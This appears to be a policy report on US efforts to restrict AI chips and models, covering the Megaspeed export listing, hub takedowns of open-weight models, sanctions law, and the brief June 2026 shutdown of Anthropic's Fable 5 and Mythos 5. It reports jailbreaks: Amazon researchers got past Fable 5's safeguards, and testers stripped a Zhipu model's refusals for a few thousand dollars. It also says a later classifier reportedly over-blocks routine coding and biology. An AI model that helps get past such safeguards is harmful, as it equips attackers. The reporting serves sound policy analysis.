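Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a major reason for the concern about those countries. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's AI chips, some of which may have gone to China.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

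BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia acted (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Officials may have needed that time to gather evidence, but the order of events suggests that a request for records can be enough to make a supplier stop selling.

The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any chips had been diverted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The American and Singaporean investigations were still under way when Liang (2026) wrote *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

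The case also shows that establishing who owns a data centre can take a lot of work. BIS listed "7Road International" as another name for both the Singaporean and the Thai company. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's links to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of companies. A cloud provider could not trace ownership this way while a customer is opening an account.

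A company with an American address can still be foreign-owned. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two companies in California that buy Nvidia's advanced chips and have Chinese parent companies. One was renamed after the United States blacklisted its parent, so software that compared only names could easily have missed the connection.

BIS has tried to deal with this through its Affiliates Rule, which applies a test like OFAC's 50 percent rule to companies owned by parties on the Entity List. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and soon suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule again requires exporters to trace their customers' owners. The November data centre rule has its own test, based on the location of the ultimate parent, and does not depend on the Affiliates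 Rule.

Even when officials know who owns an offshore data centre, they have limited means of stopping it. Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List makes it very hard for the company to obtain more American technology, because BIS will normally refuse licences, but the listing does not switch off chips already running. Similarly, existing data centres that do not get a licence under the November rule risk "future export restrictions".

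The threat of losing access to new chips should persuade an operator that wants next year's chips, but may not persuade one that already has enough or expects to lose its supply anyway. American officials can order a provider in Virginia to disconnect a customer the same day, but they may need help from the operator or the Malaysian government to disconnect a customer in Malaysia.

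## What can a model hub do about a model that anyone can download?

A model hub can take an open-weight model off its website within minutes, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

### How an open-weight model spreads

Suppose that Norvane, the fictional laboratory, publishes a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face. At two bytes per parameter, the files total 140 gigabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about 19 minutes. For most public models, they would not need an account.

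Some of those people then post the files elsewhere, perhaps on ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, or through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other without a central site holding it. Others change the model first. They can compress it to half a byte per parameter, which shrinks it to 35 gigabytes and lets it run on a well-equipped desktop computer. They can also train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and publish the result under a new name.

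| Stage | What happens | What the hub can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Norvane posts the files from its account | Remove the page and close the account |
| Download | Users copy the files | Refuse new downloads, but not recall earlier ones |
| Updates | Norvane posts a corrected or improved version | Refuse to carry it |
| Hosted use | The hub runs the model on its own servers for customers | Switch it off |
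| Modified versions | Users compress or fine-tune the model and post it again | Remove those it recognises on its own site |
| Copies elsewhere | Other hubs and file-sharing networks carry the model | Nothing |
| Private use | Users run the model on their own machines | Nothing |

A hub can find exact copies on its own site by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But any change to the file changes its hash, so this check would miss the compressed version. Honest uploaders often name the model they started from, which helps the hub find modified copies. To find the rest, the hub would have to compare the models' structure or parameters.

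Even when a product is widely used, the public may not know which model it is built on. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (November 2026) describes a congressional finding that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

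The largest models are somewhat easier to control after release, because few people own the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Many users would have to rent those chips, so a cloud provider could still cut them off if it knew which model they were running, though it usually would not know.

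### What happened after earlier takedowns

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies and tools for downloading them, but people kept sharing the files, and LLaMA became the starting point for many other models.

Hugging Face also acted on its own initiative in June 2022, when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on a notoriously offensive section of 4chan. It did so within a few days, but by then users had reportedly downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. A dangerous model from a famous laboratory would probably attract far more downloads in its first hour.

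These cases suggest that a hub is most useful before a model has spread. If officials asked it to withhold a model that nobody had yet downloaded, it could completely prevent the release on its site. If they asked a week after the release, removing the model would mainly inconvenience people who were slow to download it or didn't know where else to look.

### What the hubs' own rules allow

Hugging Face is incorporated in Delaware, so it must obey OFAC. Its *Terms of Service* (2022), since revised, required users to comply with American and other applicable sanctions and export control laws. The terms also let the company remove any content it had a concern about and close any account with or without notice. Under those terms, it would not have needed a court order or the uploader's consent to act on an emergency order.

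The same terms made a published model hard to withdraw. Anyone who published a model in a public repository (a project's folder of files) gave every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy, distribute and modify it through the site. If the publisher closed its account, Hugging Face promised to try to delete the publisher's own repositories within 90 days, but not other users' copies. Hugging Face could still use its general power to remove those copies, one repository at a time.

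GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, applies sanctions partly by location. It lists Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk as sanctioned, but has an OFAC licence to serve Iran. Such restrictions can keep people in those places from using some services, but they do little to stop anyone elsewhere from downloading a file and passing it on.

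Sanctions have seldom caused trouble for open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*. The most serious test came in 2022.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

On 8 August 2022, OFAC used IEEPA to put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on the SDN List, saying that North Korean hackers had used the software to launder more than $455 million. The listing covered the project's website and dozens of addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. Many of these addresses were smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and carry out transactions automatically, and they belonged to no person.

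Companies reacted very quickly, though they did not all interpret the order in the same way.

| Company | Response | Time after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts | Same day |
| Circle | Froze about $75,000 of its USDC stablecoin at the listed addresses | Same day |
| Infura and Alchemy, which connect apps to Ethereum | Blocked requests to the listed contracts | About a day |
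| Tether | Said it would not freeze the addresses unless authorities asked | 16 days |

None of this shut down Tornado Cash. In 2020 its developers had given up the ability to change or delete its main contracts, which ran on thousands of computers around the world. Users who could no longer use Infura could connect to Ethereum another way. Use of the mixer fell sharply but did not stop.

The order also affected innocent people. The day after the listing, someone sent small sums from Tornado Cash to celebrities' public wallet addresses, including that of the television host Jimmy Fallon. The recipients could not refuse the money, but under strict liability they might have breached the sanctions by receiving it. Aave, a lending service, then blocked some people who had received such payments from using its website. Five weeks after the listing, OFAC said it would not prioritize enforcement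 in these cases.

Later in August Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy of the Tornado Cash code on GitHub so that students and researchers could study it. On 13 September OFAC explained that Americans could copy, publish and teach the code as long as they did not engage in a forbidden transaction with Tornado Cash. GitHub restored the original repositories as read-only on 22 September, 45 days after removing them.

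GitHub had removed more than OFAC required, at least according to what OFAC said later. It had some reason to suspend the accounts of people connected with a blocked organisation, but publishing the code was lawful. A hub that received an order against an AI laboratory would face the same choice on the first day. It could greatly reduce its risk by deleting everything connected with the laboratory, including harmless research and other people's modified versions. Clear guidance issued with the order could prevent much of this unnecessary deletion.

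### What the Tornado Cash ruling means for weights

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in a Texas trial court but won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit ruled on 26 November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its powers by blocking the contracts that nobody could change.

IEEPA's blocking power covers only property. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Not even the people who wrote these smart contracts could stop anyone from using them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that they were contracts in the legal sense, or services, and left it to Congress to update IEEPA, which was passed in 1977.

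The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after adding it. In April the trial court barred OFAC from enforcing the original designation. Prosecutors nevertheless continued their case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders.

Norvane's page on Hugging Face would probably count as property under the *Van Loon* test, because Norvane can edit the page, delete it or restrict access. A downloaded copy looks more like the Tornado Cash contracts, except that Norvane may still hold copyright in the weights and can attach conditions to their use. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Such conditions would give OFAC a better argument that the developer still has an interest in the downloaded copies. A developer that gave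 its model away with no conditions might be harder to sanction effectively.

*Van Loon* binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and other judges could disagree. It also came too late to prevent the first day's takedowns. A hub that wanted to keep a model online would have to risk fines for years before learning whether it was legally right.

### The exemption for informational materials

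IEEPA has another limit that could matter more for AI. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials. Lawyers call this the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman, who proposed it. Congress passed it in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to apply regardless of a material's "format or medium of transmission". The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

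People can argue from this wording that the exemption covers open weights. Open weights are numbers that a developer has published, and researchers study them to learn how models work. The mention of CD-ROMs also suggests that Congress meant to protect more than things people can read directly. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a related free speech case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

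The exemption has already stopped an order aimed at companies that distribute software. In September 2020, the Trump administration used IEEPA to ban American app stores from offering new downloads or updates of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the ban hours before it was due to start, and a judge in Pennsylvania later reached a similar conclusion. Although the ban targeted app stores, both judges thought it indirectly restricted the videos and other material TikTok's users exchanged. Congress passed a separate law against TikTok in 2024.

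App stores distribute phone software much as hubs distribute models, but the TikTok cases are only a partial guide to hubs. The judges protected what people posted on TikTok and did not decide that the app itself was informational. By the same reasoning, a ban on Hugging Face as a whole would be very vulnerable to legal challenge, since the site carries papers and discussions as well as models. The cases did not settle whether the government could ban a single file of weights.

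The opposing view is that weights are tools. Hardly anyone reads a trillion parameters for their content, while millions of people run them to write code or, in some cases, break into computers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that code could be speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did. *Corley* was also a First Amendment case, so it does not settle what IEEPA's exemption means.

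OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations generally protect only materials that were complete when the transaction took place, and exclude work to alter or improve them. Under the Iran sanctions, for example, they also exclude exports of software subject to export control rules. That exclusion may not help OFAC much with open weights. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that export control rules have their own exception for widely disseminated software, and a model that anyone can download might qualify for it.

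The argument for protection is strongest for finished weights that someone downloads. It is weaker if an American company pays Norvane to fine-tune the model, because that work is not yet complete, and weaker still if the hub runs the model for customers, because that looks like an ordinary computing service. An IEEPA order would therefore be easiest to defend if it covered Norvane's account, payments to Norvane and the running of its models for customers. Officials in a crisis would probably care most about the downloadable weights, where an order would be hardest to defend.

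No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it plausible that Anthropic's Fable 5 model and its outputs qualify, and notes that one company made this argument in a June 2026 lawsuit. But that lawsuit challenged an order under ECRA, which has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment.

ECRA cannot easily fill the gap because it controls exports, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is already on BIS's Entity List, yet its weights remain publicly available. The government could turn to Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on foreign threats to American information technology, which officials designed with imports in mind. But that order gets its authority from IEEPA, so the exemption applies to it as well.

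### American companies that run Chinese models

A ban on a popular model may affect ordinary businesses most. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny, they found that these models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because software may fetch the same model many times and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

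Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. If OFAC blocked Alibaba, a bank would find no payment from Airbnb for these models, and Alibaba would have no Airbnb account to close.

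The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that it could replace most of them almost immediately but would need up to six months for one that was part of a larger system. A 30-day general licence would therefore give DoorDash enough time to replace most of these models, but far too little for the one that could take six months.

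The chairmen feared a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment American telephone companies kept buying after Congress had warned about it. They wrote that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). DoorDash's answer suggests that a company that knows which models it runs could move faster. Removal would be harder for companies that bought a product without knowing which model was inside it. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials" to tell buyers what a product contains.

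An order would have more influence on these companies than on criminals. Airbnb has lawyers, American offices and a lot to lose, so it would probably stop using a banned model even if the law were unclear. Hackers would keep their copies. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee chairmen cited public reports that an attacker had used a DeepSeek model to help break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Removing the model from Hugging Face then would not have taken it away from the attacker.

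Safety training offers limited protection once the weights are public. Bot Mutiny describes an assessment in which Zhipu's newest model initially refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but testers cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. A hub could require strong safeguards before accepting a model, but users could then remove them.

### Removing DeepSeek from the government

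The federal government has more control over its own computers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that it had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a procurement law, rather than IEEPA or ECRA. The order binds agencies as customers and does not require Hugging Face to take anything down.

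The U.S. order covers 102 agencies and extends to other companies' products that use DeepSeek models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Agencies had to remove these immediately or ask for an exception within 60 days, for example because they needed one for an essential task. DHS encouraged agencies to watch for unusual network traffic until they finished removing them.

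Accounts differ on when DHS issued the order. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 24 July as the date on the signed order, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also puts it in July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the letter to 26 June. If the July date is right, almost three months passed before the notice appeared in the Federal Register.

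The order is weak evidence that a quick removal is possible, because ChinaTechNews found no public sign that any of the agencies had been using DeepSeek. The difficult part would be finding DeepSeek models inside other companies' products, and agencies may have to rely on suppliers to tell them.

### Opposition to a wider ban

Nearly 200 American startups asked the Trump administration in July 2026 not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted targeted safeguards and warned that a broad ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

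The startups had an obvious interest in cheap models, and DoorDash's estimate suggests that many users could switch. But DoorDash is a large company that can pay more or test several replacements at once. A startup that had built its only product on a modified Chinese model could run out of money before it finished switching. There were also few close American substitutes. The best American open-weight model placed tenth in the ranking that the House committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

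Larger companies, including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta, feared instead that premature limits on open-weight models would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. The three were among those that signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on such models, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*.

The administration has tried to separate open-weight models from the conduct of the companies that make them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes officials defending open-weight AI while threatening sanctions over covert distillation. Sanctions on a developer could still deter American companies from using its models, even if the order did not mention the models.

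Officials have also hesitated to act against the developers, which gives people more time to download their models. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration had not listed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

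## What happened when Washington ordered two AI models cut off in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), not the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. US officials took less than a day to act against Anthropic, an American company, though they had hesitated for months to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. The case shows how quickly a willing company can shut down a popular AI model, and how many people can lose access when it does.

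### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

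On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so it had an interest in keeping Fable 5 available. It may not have run the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

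Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four hours and 40 minutes later. The 90 minutes therefore applied to the earlier phone request, not to the order.

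The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google did

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The cloud companies that sold the models acted because Anthropic asked them to. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the request that day. AWS may have ended access shortly before or after posting the notice.

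AWS had offered customers Fable 5 through both Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running AI models, and a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operated itself (AWS 2026). Anthropic could probably have closed the version it operated without help, but it needed Amazon to cut off access through Bedrock.

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June, citing Anthropic's announcement. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published the time when its cloud service lost the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists Microsoft Foundry among the services that lost it. Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable 5 on both Foundry and Google Cloud, so both must have lost it at some point.

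| Service | Lost Fable 5 | Got it back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own products | By about 10 p.m. on 12 June | 1 July |
| AWS | Notice posted at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June | Soon after 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | No published time | Soon after 1 July |
| Google Cloud | No published time | Soon after 1 July |

Some companies further down the chain were not ready. GitLab, which runs a site for software developers, still offered Fable 5 in its chat tool on 13 June. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), everyone who selected the model got an error but could switch models manually.

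Allied governments lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut it off. If foreign customers respond by switching to suppliers outside the United States, a later American order will affect fewer of them.

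### Why the letter worked when the phone calls did not

Anthropic resisted hours of persuasion but obeyed a written order in less than five hours. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg. After receiving it, Anthropic's managers could no longer plausibly deny knowing what the government had forbidden, which would have made wilfulness much easier for prosecutors to prove.

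Anthropic might have been able to act faster. Amodei and his colleagues were still talking to the administration after learning that the controls were coming, and nobody has published how the time was divided between talks and engineering. Officials who wanted the model offline on Friday morning waited much longer than five hours.

The conditions for enforcement were also about as favourable as they could be. Anthropic is an American company with American managers, it ran the models itself, and it complied while publicly objecting. Amazon had raised the alarm and was unlikely to resist. A foreign developer with its own servers could have ignored the letter.

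### How serious was the bypass?

The two sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked it to act, but they disagree about how dangerous this was.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

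Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Nolan notes that the outlet did not know what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation.

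Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the bypass reveal a few minor, already known flaws. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

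Several outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after the company shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

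Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave hackers little they could not get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also do not show what else the same method might have unlocked in a model as capable as Mythos 5. Officials may have worried more about that than about the particular flaws, since one told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable.

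It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. The company's side describes a sudden deadline with no explanation, while officials describe hours of discussion. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model without sharing their evidence.

### What an "is informed" letter does

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. BIS does not have to consult the public before sending one or publish it afterwards, and this one became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

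Kessler told the committee that BIS can also send "is informed" letters without formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments do review applications for export licences, so it can be easier for BIS to impose a licence requirement than for a company to get the licence.

Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement rather than an outright ban. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's website, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. But Anthropic could hardly apply on behalf of every foreign user of a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

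Lutnick cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation about military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the second citation odd because that regulation applies to users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

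The licence requirement applied to sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign nationals on American soil. The last of these is a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in Ohio, export law treats this as an export to France. The rule does not cover lawful permanent residents (green card holders).

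### Is using a model an export?

These rules fit a company that hands over a blueprint or a file. A Fable 5 user sends a request to a server and gets a reply, but never receives the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What might count as the export | Argument for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | API users never receive them, so the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff |
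| The model's replies | Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks | The letter named the two models and did not identify any dangerous kind of reply |
| Access to the running model | A user who collects enough replies can train a rival model on them | BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |

The order depended mostly on the third theory, because only a control on access would justify cutting off ordinary users. BIS made that theory harder to defend in 2016, when it said that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if using Fable 5 is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

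The government's best answer is probably distillation, which suggests that access to a model gradually transfers its technology. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary finished software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be strange to treat the slower and less certain copying of an AI model more strictly.

The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January also counts against the government. Rozenshtein takes it as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use. That is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

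The government might have a stronger case over copies of the model on other companies' machines. Amazon ran Fable 5 on Bedrock, which lets customers choose a region for their data. If any copies of the weights were in data centres abroad, sending a new copy there would look like an ordinary export. BIS could have restricted that without claiming any power over users in the United States.

The Biden administration had added some model weights to the list of controlled technologies, but BIS withdrew that rule in May 2025, so it had no ready-made rule for weights at the time of the June 2026 order. Rozenshtein still considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis, partly because it exempts informational materials.

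### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web, the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. It also planned to ask the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

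Legion argued that the order went beyond what either ECRA or IEEPA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the suit. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether using a model through an API is an export, so BIS could send another letter based on the same theory.

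Short emergency orders may often escape court review this way. Legion took 11 days to file its complaint, and the order lasted 18. A company that wants a ruling would probably have to sue within a day or two and persuade a judge to hold an urgent hearing. Anthropic was in the best position to do that but chose to negotiate instead.

### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington the weekend after the shutdown to meet White House officials. On 18 June, several members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about what the order meant for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

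Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick calling them "certain trusted partners". He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

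Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5 but could not know who would be using Fable 5, which was open to the public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The new letter covered both models and also ended the requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and GitHub announced the same day that it had restored the model in Copilot (post reproduced in traeai, 2026). Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would "be returning soon". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access shortly after 1 July.

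Anthropic accepted three conditions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It would look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own announcement lists more specific commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
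- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report, and says the classifier works more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and even basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

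Other developers now have reason to expect similar treatment. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict a model if its developer stayed outside the scheme, and that the industry now knew this. One person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

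### Could the government have cut off fewer people?

Americans and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic went further than the order required by cutting these users off, but it had little choice that evening because it could not tell them apart from its other users.

If Anthropic had blocked only users who appeared to be abroad, most Americans would have kept their access, but so would foreign nationals in the United States, in breach of the order. Anthropic could have asked users to state their nationality, but anyone could have lied. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig responded to the shutdown by advising companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

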